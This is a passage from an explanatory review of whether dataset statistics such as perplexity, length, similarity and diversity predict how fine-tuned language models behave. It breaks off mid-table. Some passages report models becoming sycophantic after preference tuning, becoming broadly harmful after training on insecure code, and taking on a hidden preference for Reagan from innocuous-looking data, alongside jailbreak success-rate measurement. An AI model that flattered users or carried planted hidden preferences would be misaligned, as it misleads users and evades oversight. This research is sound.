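# How Well Dataset Statistics Predict the Behavior of Fine-Tuned Models

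## What does it mean to predict a model's behavior from its training data?

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned from a very large body of general text. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, keep to a company's format or answer questions in a field such as medicine. The fine-tuning set is tiny compared with the pretraining data, yet it can change the model's behavior considerably, sometimes in ways nobody intended. Developers usually discover these changes by training the model and testing it. A growing number of researchers are trying to predict them before training, using measurements of the dataset.

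Predicting a model's behavior from its training data involves four things. The starting model is the model just before this fine-tuning, whether it has only been pretrained or already follows instructions. The fine-tuning set is the text it will train on. The recipe covers the remaining choices, such as the training method, the size of each update (the learning rate), the number of examples per update (the batch size) and the number of passes over the data (epochs). The behavior is whatever a tester measures afterwards, such as accuracy on an exam or the share of dangerous requests the model goes along with. A dataset-level statistic is a number, or a list of numbers, that a developer can compute from the fine-tuning set before training, with or without the starting model. A forecast uses these statistics to predict the behavior. Attribution starts with a behavior that has already appeared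 and looks for the examples responsible for it, which is easier in one respect because the investigator knows what to look for.

Fine-tuning datasets are usually too large to read. The 7-billion-parameter Instruct version of Olmo 3, a family of models with public training data, was fine-tuned on about 2.2 million example responses and 260,000 pairs of better and worse responses, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that training on preference pairs more than doubled the rate at which the 7B model sycophantically agreed with users. In 125,000 of those pairs, one answer was ranked higher simply because it came from a much larger model. Training on these alone produced more sycophancy than training only on the pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged. A useful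 statistic would have distinguished the two kinds of pairs before training.

### How fine-tuning works

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides training after pretraining into supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Dataset statistics suit the first two best because the responses used in them usually exist before training begins, whereas in reinforcement learning the model generates responses during training.

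Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given responses to given prompts. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each update raises the probability it assigns to the next token of the response, given the prompt and the response so far. Training maximizes the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities over the dataset. Developers commonly leave prompt tokens out of the sum because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the model should learn to answer the user's question rather than predict it. A statistic averaged over both prompts and responses therefore includes text that the model isn't trained to produce.

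Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. DPO compares the model with a frozen reference, normally a copy of the starting model. For each response, it computes the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the model in training and its probability under the reference. If this value is *a* for the preferred response and *b* for the rejected one, the loss is −log σ(β(*a* − *b*)), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. Training widens the gap between *a* and *b*, and pushes hardest on pairs where *b* is still larger than *a*. Because the model learns from the difference between the two responses, a statistic of the preferred responses alone leaves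 out part of what it is trained on.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes the weights using fewer computing resources, and works with either method. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze each weight matrix W and train only a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 64 (the width of the thin matrices), B and A together have about 524,000, or 3% of that. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) found that, at matched settings on nine models, LoRA recovered a median 98% of the improvement in held-out loss that training all the weights achieved. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found no gap on small and medium datasets, but LoRA fell behind once a dataset exceeded what the thin matrices could hold. Both results mainly concern loss and task performance, so they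 make it only plausible that a safety prediction that works for LoRA also works for full fine-tuning.

In the LoRA runs of O'Neill and colleagues, the choice among four datasets accounted for 56–87% of the variation in final loss, while learning rate and batch size accounted for at most 7% each. This is encouraging for prediction from data, but the analysis left out 38 runs that ended no better than the untrained model, all at the highest learning rate. Dataset statistics alone cannot predict failures caused by too high a learning rate.

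### What a predictor needs to see

The predictors that take the least compute use only the text. They include average length, variety of vocabulary, the share of near-duplicates, and similarity to some target text, which a developer can measure by counting shared words or by comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) from a small separate model. Other predictors require running the starting model on the text. The main one is perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. More demanding predictors use the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an output, or its gradients, which give the direction in which each weight would move to make an example more probable. The most demanding option before full training is a short trial run.

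*Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (Yin and Rush, 2024) calculates how much compute different dataset statistics require, measured in forward passes. One forward pass runs an example through the model once. Counting words takes almost no compute, and a small embedding model takes a small fraction of a pass. Perplexity takes one pass and a gradient about three. For the paper's pool of instruction data, embeddings took 4.4 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, while perplexity took 1.5 × 10¹⁸ and a gradient method 8.3 × 10¹⁸ with a 7-billion-parameter model. Activations are a partial exception to the order, since the same pass produces both them and perplexity. The activation-based predictor in *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) took 449 seconds of GPU time, compared with 2,519 for the corresponding LoRA training.

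Prediction methods that use more compute can capture more about how a dataset will affect a particular model. A statistic computed from the text alone is the same for every starting model, so it can't explain why a dataset damages one model and leaves another unharmed. Perplexity does vary with the model, but it is a single number, and it can be high because the subject is unfamiliar or because the text is badly written. A gradient also gives the direction in which training would change the weights, but it describes only the first step, and the weights will have changed after a few hundred steps. A trial run tracks those changes through part of the training.

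Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, formalize the last part of this argument. The expected squared error of the best possible predictor cannot grow as the trial gets longer, because an observer who has seen 100 training steps still knows everything they knew after 50. They split that error into a part that more steps remove, with diminishing returns, and a floor that would remain even for someone who had watched the whole run. The removable part comes from chance in training. Two runs with the same data and recipe can end at different scores because the random order of the examples differed, and watching a run for longer reveals where it is heading. They attribute the floor to a poor match between data and model and to randomness in the task itself, and expect it to be high where labels are noisy. The guarantee applies to an ideal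 predictor, so a real one, fitted to a modest number of past runs, can still get worse when given more inputs.

In practice the gain can be smaller than the order suggests. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and predicted each run's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects. Their typical error (root mean square) on unseen runs was 3.50 percentage points with 14 dataset features, 3.38 with 10 features from a 100-step trial run, and 1.47 with both sets. Because the dataset features included perplexity, the comparison does not show how well the text alone predicts accuracy. The results do suggest that a trial run is more useful as a supplement to the dataset features, which take less compute, than as a replacement for them.

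Using more information to select data is not always worth the extra compute. When Yin and Rush counted scoring and training against a single compute budget, word matching and embeddings beat perplexity and gradients for 7-billion-parameter models. Perplexity and gradients did better only when a 7-billion-parameter model selected the data for a 70-billion-parameter model.

### Ranking, picking and forecasting

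Papers on this subject often treat three tasks as one. The first is ranking whole datasets, as when a developer with five candidates wants to know which one will help most or harm least. The second is picking examples within a dataset, as when a developer with 100,000 examples wants to keep the best 10,000 or throw out the worst 100. The third is predicting how often a model will behave a certain way, as when a developer with a single dataset and a safety limit needs to know whether the trained model will fulfil 5% of harmful requests or 40%.

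Yin and Rush set out the standard formulation of selecting training data, which is to find the subset of at most K examples that gives the best trained model. Since nobody can try every subset, the usual methods score each example separately and keep the top K. This assumes that an example's value does not depend much on the other examples selected. Wang and colleagues distinguish predicting a whole dataset's effect from flagging single examples, and attempt only the former.

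An invented example shows how much the tasks can differ. The same model is fine-tuned separately on five datasets, A to E, and a predictor forecasts the attack success rate (ASR) of each resulting model. ASR is the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils.

| Dataset | Forecast ASR | Measured ASR | Forecast rank | Measured rank | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 12% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
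| B | 6% | 30% | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 9% | 25% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 12% | 48% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 15% | 70% | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Spearman correlation, written ρ, measures agreement between two orderings. A value of 1 means identical order, 0 means no relation and −1 means exact reversal. The calculation uses the difference between each dataset's ranks in the two orderings, and here the squares of these differences add up to 2. With *n* datasets and no ties, ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), so for these five datasets ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The predictor therefore ranks the datasets very well, but with only five, a random ordering would reach 0.9 or more about 4% of the time.

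The forecast is useless for predicting levels. It is 28 points too low on average, and a developer who accepted every dataset with a forecast under 20% would accept all five, even though four of them raise the model's ASR above 20%. Forecasts can also be close to the actual levels but rank the datasets wrongly. If three datasets lead to ASRs of 10%, 11% and 12% and the forecasts are 12%, 11% and 10%, every forecast is within two points, but the order is reversed.

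The predictor may also be no help in picking out the harmful examples within a dataset. If it scores responses by the template they are written in, every example in E gets the same score, including the hundred that caused the harm. A different score might separate those hundred from the rest of E but still fail to rank the datasets correctly, because it is higher for longer texts and so gives a dataset of long, harmless essays the worst average.

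Real results show the same split. In the *TuneAhead* experiments of Luo and colleagues, forecasts from dataset features alone had a 0.99 correlation with the true scores, yet only 15% of them fell within one percentage point of the truth and 49% within three. The correlation could stay high despite misses of several points because the true scores varied so widely, with a standard deviation of roughly 17 points, judging from the published errors. Errors can be far larger for safety-related behavior. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on innocuous-looking text that carried a hidden preference for Ronald Reagan. The share of answers naming him as favorite leader rose from 9.4% to 98.4%. Their method correctly predicted an increase, but its forecast of 22% was 76 points too low.

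### Reading the scores

Pearson correlation also runs from −1 to 1, but it uses the values themselves and measures how closely the points fall along a straight line. It is 0.94 for the invented table. Forecasts that are all too low by the same amount, or by the same factor, do not lower the correlation.

R² can reveal that error, depending on how it is calculated. In its strict form, it is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared forecast errors to the sum of squared distances of the outcomes from their mean. Perfect forecasts score 1, and guessing the mean every time scores 0. The table's forecasts score −1.57, much worse than guessing the mean. Some researchers instead report the square of the Pearson correlation, which here is 0.89. That measures how good the forecasts would be after rescaling them with the best-fitting line, and finding that line requires outcomes from models that have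 already been trained.

The usual measure for picking examples is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Chance gives an AUC of 0.5, and so does the template score within dataset E. When harmful examples are rare, a filter with a high AUC can still produce many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 examples are harmful, a filter that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones has an AUC above 0.9, but 495 of the 585 examples it flags are harmless.

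ASR, the outcome that the predictor aims at, has problems of its own. In the baseline form described in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), testers send a set of harmful requests unaltered, and a judge decides from the first answer to each request whether it succeeded. Many studies wrap the requests in a jailbreak, a piece of text meant to get around the model's refusals. Either way, the figure depends on the judge and on the requests, some of which turn out to be harmless. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), sending the same requests repeatedly gave an apparent ASR of 100% when the check only looked for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model graded the answers, and about 42% when the researchers read them informally. A predictor that forecasts one of these numbers well may do badly on the others.

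### Capability and safety as targets

Most of the predictors began as tools for predicting capability, meaning whether a dataset will make a model better at a task. For this purpose, the fine-tuning set contains examples of the wanted behavior, and loss on held-out examples of the same kind is a fair proxy for performance. O'Neill and colleagues found that lower loss correlated with higher judged quality when the model, dataset and recipe family were fixed (ρ between −0.38 and −0.88), but the relation did not carry over between model families.

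Safety has no such proxy, because the behavior in question usually appears on requests that look nothing like the training data, as when a model trained to write insecure code becomes harmful in ordinary conversation. Held-out loss can improve while this happens. Luo and colleagues state that *TuneAhead* is not a safety filter, and its exam-score results don't justify using it as one.

Studies have to measure safety and task performance together. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) argues that safety studies often neglect whether the fine-tuned model learned its task. Fine-tuning that barely changes a model tends to leave its refusals intact. Fine-tuning that breaks a model may cause it to answer harmful requests with gibberish, which automated safety judges don't score reliably. If a predictor correctly forecast a low attack success rate in either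 case, it would seem to have identified a safe dataset when the training had failed.

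## Do perplexity, length and similarity predict benchmark gains?

Developers who fine-tune for capability usually want a higher score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. The benchmark gain is the fine-tuned model's score minus the starting model's. Researchers have tried to predict it from simple statistics of the fine-tuning set, mainly its perplexity, the average length of its examples and its similarity to the benchmark. Perplexity has been the best predictor, but only for choosing between datasets for a particular model. When researchers used it to choose between models, it did worse than chance.

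### How to calculate perplexity

A language model reads a text one token at a time and, before each token, gives a probability to everything that could come next. Perplexity summarizes how high the probabilities of the actual tokens were. If the *n* tokens of a text had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, each given the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*)

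Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. Their natural logarithms are −0.693, −1.386 and −2.303, which add up to −4.382. Dividing by three and changing the sign gives 1.461, so the perplexity is exp(1.461), or 4.31. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 4.3 equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1. If the third token had a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the perplexity would be 20, so one odd name or typing error can greatly raise the perplexity of a short text.

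Perplexities from different models aren't strictly comparable, because models split text into tokens differently. The three tokens above have a joint probability of 0.0125. If another model gave the same text the same joint probability but split it into four tokens, its perplexity would be 2.99. Perplexity also depends on how the average is taken. Luo and colleagues give two formulas for it in the appendix to *TuneAhead*. One divides by the number of tokens, as above. The other divides by the number of examples, which would give long examples a high perplexity even if every token were easy to predict.

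### What a low perplexity might mean

There are good reasons to expect low-perplexity data to help. A thousand examples are too few to teach a model much about a new subject, but they can teach it to use what it learned in pretraining, for example by answering a question instead of continuing with more questions. If the text is already familiar, training has little else to change. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) explain their results similarly in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, arguing that low-perplexity data requires little learning or unlearning. They also examined the internal representations of one model, OLMo-7B, and found that after fine-tuning on a math dataset, its representations of the non-math datasets became harder to tell apart. They infer that data close to what the model already predicts well would do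 less of this damage.

On the other hand, a model has little to learn from text it can already predict. Fine-tuning pushes up the model's score for each correct token by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. A token with a probability of 0.99 gets a fiftieth of the push that a token with a probability of 0.5 gets, and at a perplexity of 1 there would be no push. Perplexity can also be low because the examples all follow the same template, whatever they contain.

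If both arguments are right, the most useful data should be neither too easy nor too hard. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports this pattern in experiments with Qwen2.5-Math models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The models were fine-tuned on separate groups of math problems, divided by the length of their worked solutions as a measure of difficulty. Gains rose with difficulty up to the middle of the range, then fell. Easy data also stopped helping sooner as the training set grew, and the best difficulty depended on the amount of data. Solution length is not perplexity, so this is only indirect evidence. But if perplexity behaves similarly, it will correlate negatively with gains among hard datasets and positively among easy ones, so the sign a researcher finds will depend on which datasets they compare.

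What the model already knows also affects results on factual questions. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, fine-tuned five Llama models on sets of questions grouped by how well each model had mastered the answers. With 1,920 training examples, results varied by more than 12% with the level of mastery. Models did best with 240 examples, and those trained on 1,920 did up to 14% worse.

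### Ten models and ten datasets

Harada and colleagues ran the broadest test of perplexity as a predictor of benchmark gains. They fine-tuned 12 models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters that had only been pretrained. Four were mainly English, four Chinese and four Japanese, and several of the Chinese and Japanese models were versions of Llama 3 or Mistral with further pretraining. The ten fine-tuning datasets were all in English and covered general instructions, code, math and older language tasks such as trivia questions. Each model was trained on 1,000 random examples from each dataset for 10 epochs, once with LoRA and once updating all the weights. The researchers repeated part of the work with 20,000 examples on three of the models. The 12 benchmarks tested math, coding, factual knowledge, exam questions in three languages and instruction following.

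Of the 1,070 training runs, 1,059 finished and 11 ran out of memory. The main results cover ten of the base models, because testing problems made Gemma2-9B and Swallow-Mistral-7B hard to compare with the others. The number of fine-tuned models makes the evidence look broader than it is, because some are snapshots of a single run after successive epochs and others were trained on mixtures of the same ten datasets. For any one base model and benchmark, the perplexity analysis compares ten datasets, so a Pearson correlation must exceed about 0.63 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level.

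Datasets with lower perplexity under the starting model tended to produce larger gains. Harada and colleagues describe a clear correlation "in many tasks and models", which is more cautious than the claim in their abstract that perplexity "consistently" predicts effectiveness. They plot the correlations for individual models and tasks but do not state the coefficients in the text or give a single figure for the overall strength of the relationship.

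Much of the pattern could come from FLAN, a collection of older language tasks rewritten as instructions. Three of the ten datasets are parts of FLAN, and it lowered scores on most benchmarks. Its answers are often only a few words long, which gives a model little context for predicting them. If FLAN also had the highest perplexity, the correlation may partly reflect that FLAN is poor training data for a model that has to answer open questions.

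### Length and similarity

Average length correlated only modestly with gains. The table lists the datasets whose effects Harada and colleagues describe. They are ordered from shortest to longest, except that the three parts of FLAN share a row.

| Dataset | Average words per example | Main effect across models |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN (three parts) | 22, 42 and 262 | Lower scores on most benchmarks |
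| Alpaca | 122 | Consistent gains |
| MathInstruct | 125 | Gains mainly in math |
| OpenMathInstruct | 140 | Gains mainly in math |
| Magicoder | 300 | Gains in coding and several other areas |
| LIMA | 392 | No substantial gains |
| UltraChat | 397 | Consistent gains |

Examples in LIMA and UltraChat have almost the same average length, but UltraChat produced consistent gains and LIMA did not. Alpaca also produced consistent gains, with examples less than a third as long. Length may still matter within one kind of data, where longer examples tend to be harder, as in the math experiments above.

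The length of training examples can also predict a model's scores well after one stage of training but poorly after the next. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) studies models trained on math problems with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Training on the shortest examples raised scores faster during fine-tuning than training on randomly chosen ones, but high scores after fine-tuning did not reliably lead to large gains from reinforcement learning. A developer who chose short examples because they gave the best fine-tuning score could therefore end up with a weaker model after both stages.

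Harada and colleagues measured the similarity between each dataset and each benchmark with BERTScore. This method matches every token in one text with the closest token in the other, using embeddings from a small language model, and averages the similarities. Across all pairs of datasets and benchmarks, the correlation between this score and the average gain was 0.112, which was not statistically significant and accounted for about 1% of the variation in gains.

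The subject of the data can still matter. Both math datasets raised math scores in particular, and Magicoder did the same for coding. FLAN's one named success was on NaturalQuestions, whose questions are part of the FLAN data. A single correlation over all pairs of datasets and benchmarks can obscure such effects, since Alpaca and UltraChat improved scores on many benchmarks that they don't particularly resemble. BERTScore is also a crude way to compare whole datasets, because it was designed to compare pairs of sentences. Similarity seems more useful for picking examples than for ranking datasets. In Yin and Rush's compute comparison, which concerned picking examples, word matching and embeddings beat perplexity for 7-billion-parameter models. Separate experiments test whether similarity can predict a loss of safety.

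### Differences between models

The same dataset can help one model and do little for another. To measure this, Harada and colleagues calculated two sets of correlations within each model. One showed which benchmarks tended to improve together, and the other showed which datasets had similar effects. The relationships between benchmarks were much the same in every model, so a dataset that improved one math test usually improved the other. The relationships between datasets varied significantly more from model to model (p < 0.01), and two datasets that complemented each other in one model could conflict in another.

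The models still had a lot in common. Five underlying patterns accounted for more than 90% of the variation in gains across models, and models from the same family responded alike. Text-only statistics such as length and BERTScore can't explain the differences between models, because they are the same for every model. Perplexity depends on the model, so in principle it could explain them. But Harada and colleagues compared datasets within each model, which does not show that the model with the lowest perplexity on a dataset will gain the most from it.

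Harada and colleagues studied only one size class and leave open whether their patterns hold for larger models. Larger models generally have lower perplexity on the same text, so a perplexity cutoff that worked at 7 billion parameters would be wrong at 70 billion. The order of the datasets might change as well. In the math experiments of *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, stronger models could learn from difficult data that gave weaker models limited gains. The datasets that help a very large model most may therefore have higher perplexity than those that suit a small model.

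Another limit is that none of the 12 starting models had learned to follow instructions. Training on 20,000 examples did not consistently improve accuracy over training on 1,000, which suggests that much of the gain came from learning to answer in the expected format. Many developers start from a model that can already do this, and perplexity may be less informative when that gain is not available.

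### Choosing between models

Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, tested whether perplexity can identify the better of two starting models. They continued pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model in 50 ways, each on 100 billion tokens, varying the training objective, mix of sources, learning rate and selection of documents. They then fine-tuned all 50 models on the same datasets for commonsense reasoning, answering questions with retrieved documents, and answering questions from memory.

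The 50 variants form 1,225 pairs. Predicting that the variant with lower perplexity would do better after fine-tuning was right in only 33% of pairs for commonsense reasoning, 38% for questions with documents and 35% for questions from memory. Random guessing would be right half the time. Perplexity was still informative, because choosing the variant with higher perplexity would have been right in roughly 62% to 67% of pairs.

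The likely reason is the training objective. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token. Some variants had trained on next-token prediction, while others had trained to fill in missing passages, which made them worse at predicting the next token but often better after fine-tuning. For example, two variants differed only in their objective. The one trained on next-token prediction had a perplexity of about 2.6 and scored about 71% on commonsense reasoning after fine-tuning. The one trained to fill in missing passages had a worse perplexity of about 3.3 but scored about 75%.

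Other measurements did better. Perplexity on missing passages correctly predicted the better model in 61% to 70% of pairs. A short test, in which each model saw five worked examples and then answered questions using retrieved documents, was right in 70% to 77%. Zeng and colleagues also trained a classifier on five such measurements, which reached 73% to 75% on models left out of its training. The classifier was right about 90% of the time for the fifth of pairs with the largest difference in final score, but close to chance for the fifth with the smallest.

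This doesn't contradict Harada and colleagues, who kept the model the same, varied the fine-tuning set and measured perplexity on that set. Zeng and colleagues compared different models fine-tuned on the same sets, and measured perplexity on the Pile, a large general collection of text. A model's perplexity on general text is a poor guide to its perplexity on a particular fine-tuning set. Both findings could therefore be true of the same 50 variants: the datasets with the lowest perplexity for each variant might produce its largest gains, even though variants with lower perplexity on the Pile tend to perform worse after fine-tuning. A developer can reasonably use perplexity to compare datasets for a model they have already chosen, but these results don't support using it to choose the model.

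### From ranking to forecasting

A correlation can help a developer choose a dataset, but it doesn't give an expected score. In *TuneAhead*, Luo and colleagues also tested how well perplexity alone could predict MMLU scores. The figures below are the predictors' typical errors on held-out runs, in percentage points.

| Starting model | Runs | Perplexity alone | All 14 dataset features | Dataset features and 100-step trial run |
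|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Over 1,300 | 6.58 | 3.50 | 1.47 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 400 | 10.01 | Not reported | 5.02 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 450 | 9.37 | Not reported | 3.75 |

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the main model, always guessing the average score misses by roughly 17 points. Using perplexity alone cuts that error by about three-fifths. Adding the other 13 dataset features, such as length, vocabulary and the share of near-duplicates, brings the total reduction to about four-fifths without any trial run. The 14 features describe only the data, so the forecast is the same for every learning rate and batch size. Some of the remaining error probably comes from differences in the training recipe, which the trial run can detect.

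The wider set of features also gave better predictions on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. When Luo and colleagues evaluated the same fine-tuned models on it, the typical prediction error was 6.33 points with perplexity alone and 3.90 with all 14 dataset features. Among the dataset features, they single out the shares of outlying examples and near-duplicates, rather than perplexity, as the main influences on the MMLU forecasts.

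These errors are probably smaller than a developer would see with a new dataset. Luo and colleagues built their collection from public instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly. They took samples of different sizes, separated the data by subject, corrupted up to 20% of the labels and added examples written by a language model. They then split the runs at random into a set for fitting the predictor and a set for testing it. A dataset in the test set could therefore be closely related to several used for fitting. The predictor may also have partly learned to recognize damage that the researchers had introduced. A stricter test would hold out every dataset made from one source, such as Dolly.

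Luo and colleagues fitted separate predictors for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-0.5B, each using hundreds of completed runs of that same model, so the results don't show that a predictor transfers to an unseen model. They describe the results as evidence that the method is portable, but say that a substantially different model may need some runs of its own for calibration. The errors were much larger than for the main model, which they attribute to the smaller number of runs. They don't report results from the dataset features alone on these two models, so it is unclear how accurate predictions for them would be without a trial run.

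Whether an error of a few points matters depends on how the prediction is used. Luo and colleagues used the full predictor, including the trial run, to decide which runs were worth completing. With a pass mark of 55% on MMLU, it selected 36% of the test runs and kept 94.5% of all the runs that reached the mark, which would have saved 58% of the compute. The predictor was much better at ruling out poor runs than at identifying the very best ones. With a pass mark of 70%, which only about 11 of the 370 test runs reached, it still kept 84% of the successes, but these made up just over a quarter of the runs it selected.

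### How many examples a task needs

Developers may also want to know how many examples to collect. In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Je and Raffel (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30 tasks in fields such as law, medicine and finance, using between 50 and 5,000 examples. Accuracy improved almost at once on some tasks, but barely changed on others until the training set passed a certain size. Je and Raffel scored each task from 0 to 1 by averaging the model's progress from its original accuracy toward human-level accuracy as the amount of data grew on a logarithmic scale. A high score means that a few examples are enough.

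A model's confidence is the average probability it gives to its own answers. It is related to perplexity but can be calculated without the correct answers. Confidence was a weak predictor of this number, with an average error of 0.133 and no statistically significant relationship. The size of the gradients did about as well, with an error of 0.130.

A measure of agreement between examples worked better. Je and Raffel took 32 examples from the tenth of the data on which the model was least confident, calculated the direction in which each would change the weights, and took the median similarity between these directions. When the directions were similar, the model tended to learn the task from less data. The Spearman correlation was 0.675, and the average error fell to 0.086. Because the method needs only 32 labeled examples, a developer can use it before paying people to label thousands.

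The same measure was the best predictor for Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, but the formula for converting it into a predicted score differed between models. A similarity of 0.2 corresponds to a predicted score of 0.42 for Llama and 0.52 for Mistral. Je and Raffel point out that someone only has to fit the formula once for each model, and others can then use it for new tasks. If nobody has fitted the formula for a model, the first forecast would still require fine-tuning that model on a range of other tasks.

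## Do diversity and quality scores pick better training data?

Most methods for picking examples from a dataset try to keep either a varied set or the best examples. Researchers have devised scores for both, and a paper that proposes a new score usually reports that it beats random selection. Other researchers who retested these scores mostly couldn't reproduce the advantage. Scores for the quality or difficulty of single examples often did worse than random selection, while methods that kept the selection varied did about as well or slightly better. The largest gains came from choosing examples similar to a task the developer already had in mind.

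### How to measure diversity

The simplest diversity measures count words. The type-token ratio is the number of different words in a dataset divided by the total number of words. Distinct-n does the same for runs of *n* words, so distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number of two-word sequences. Entropy accounts for how often each word appears. If word *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of the text, the entropy is −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, which is highest when all words are equally common. Self-BLEU measures how much the word sequences in each text overlap with those in the rest of the dataset, so a low value means high diversity.

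Word counts treat "doctor" and "physician" as unrelated, but measures based on embeddings compare meanings. One is the average distance between pairs of examples, where distance can be 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Another is the Vendi score, which for *n* examples uses the *n* by *n* matrix of similarities between all pairs, with 1s on the diagonal. If the eigenvalues of this matrix divided by *n* are λ, the score is exp(−Σ λ log λ). It estimates the effective number of distinct examples in the dataset, from 1 if all the examples are identical to *n* if every pair has similarity 0.

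The two kinds of measure can disagree, as two invented datasets of three requests each show. Dataset A rewords a single question: "Explain how rain forms", "Describe where showers originate" and "Say what causes precipitation". Dataset B uses the same phrasing to ask about different topics: "Explain how rain forms", "Explain how banks fail" and "Explain how muscles grow". Suppose an embedding model gives every pair in A a similarity of 0.9 and every pair in B a similarity of 0.3.

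| Measure | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 12/12 = 1.00 | 8/12 = 0.67 |
| Distinct-2 | 9/9 = 1.00 | 7/9 = 0.78 |
| Entropy | 2.48 | 1.94 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Vendi score | 1.34 | 2.76 |

For A, the eigenvalues are 0.933, 0.033 and 0.033, which give an entropy of 0.291 and a Vendi score of exp(0.291), or 1.34. A is more diverse than B by every word-based measure but less diverse by both embedding-based ones. Neither ranking is wrong, because A might teach a model to cope with different phrasings, while B covers more subjects.

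Word-based measures also depend on dataset size. Common words repeat as a dataset grows, so its type-token ratio falls even if the new examples are as varied as the old ones. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, found that vocabulary grew much faster in people's answers than in language models' answers, so the gap between the two depends on how much text a researcher compares. The gap also depended on the measure. On a scale derived from Self-BLEU, the human answers scored 89 out of 100 and the models' answers 80, but the average embedding distances were nearly equal, at 0.97 and 0.95.

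### How to score quality

Some methods use a language model to score quality. *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) describes two of them. AlpaGasus has GPT-3.5 rate each example from 1 to 5 and keeps the highest-rated. DEITA trains its own scorer to make rating cheaper, then builds up the selection gradually. It is also partly a diversity method, because it checks how similar each candidate is to the examples already selected. A third method, SelectIT, uses ratings from the model to be trained and gives more weight to the ratings that model is confident about.

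Other scores come from the model's loss. The best known is instruction-following difficulty (IFD). Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, give the formula as

IFD = loss on the response given the instruction / loss on the response alone

where loss is the average negative log-probability per token. Suppose a response has a loss of 2.0 on its own and 1.2 when the model sees the instruction first. Its IFD is 0.6, because the instruction made the response much easier to predict. A value near 1 means that the instruction hardly helped. The method keeps examples with high values, on the theory that the model hasn't yet learned to follow those instructions.

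A high IFD can have less useful causes. The response may not answer the instruction, so the instruction wouldn't help predict it. Length also matters. Xia and colleagues point out that short texts tend to have very high perplexity, and the instructions that IFD picked from one large dataset averaged only 42 tokens.

### Does diversity go with better results?

The most direct way to test a diversity measure is to fine-tune models on datasets that differ in diversity and compare the models. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Macro to Micro*, did this with general chat data. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, varied the diversity of text written by a language model. Schaffelder and Gatt compared fine-tuning on answers from one model with fine-tuning on answers from several.

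| Study | Fine-tuning sets | Models fine-tuned | Correlation with results | Size held fixed? | Quality held fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | About 42 at each of three sizes | Mostly Llama-2-7B | 0.58 for response entropy, 0.73 for response length | Yes | Mostly, as one model rewrote all responses |
| Zhu and colleagues | Seven diversity levels for each of two tasks | GPT-2 (124M), Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B | No coefficient | Yes | Only in part |
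| Schaffelder and Gatt | Six from language models, one from people | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | No coefficient | Number of examples, but not length | No |

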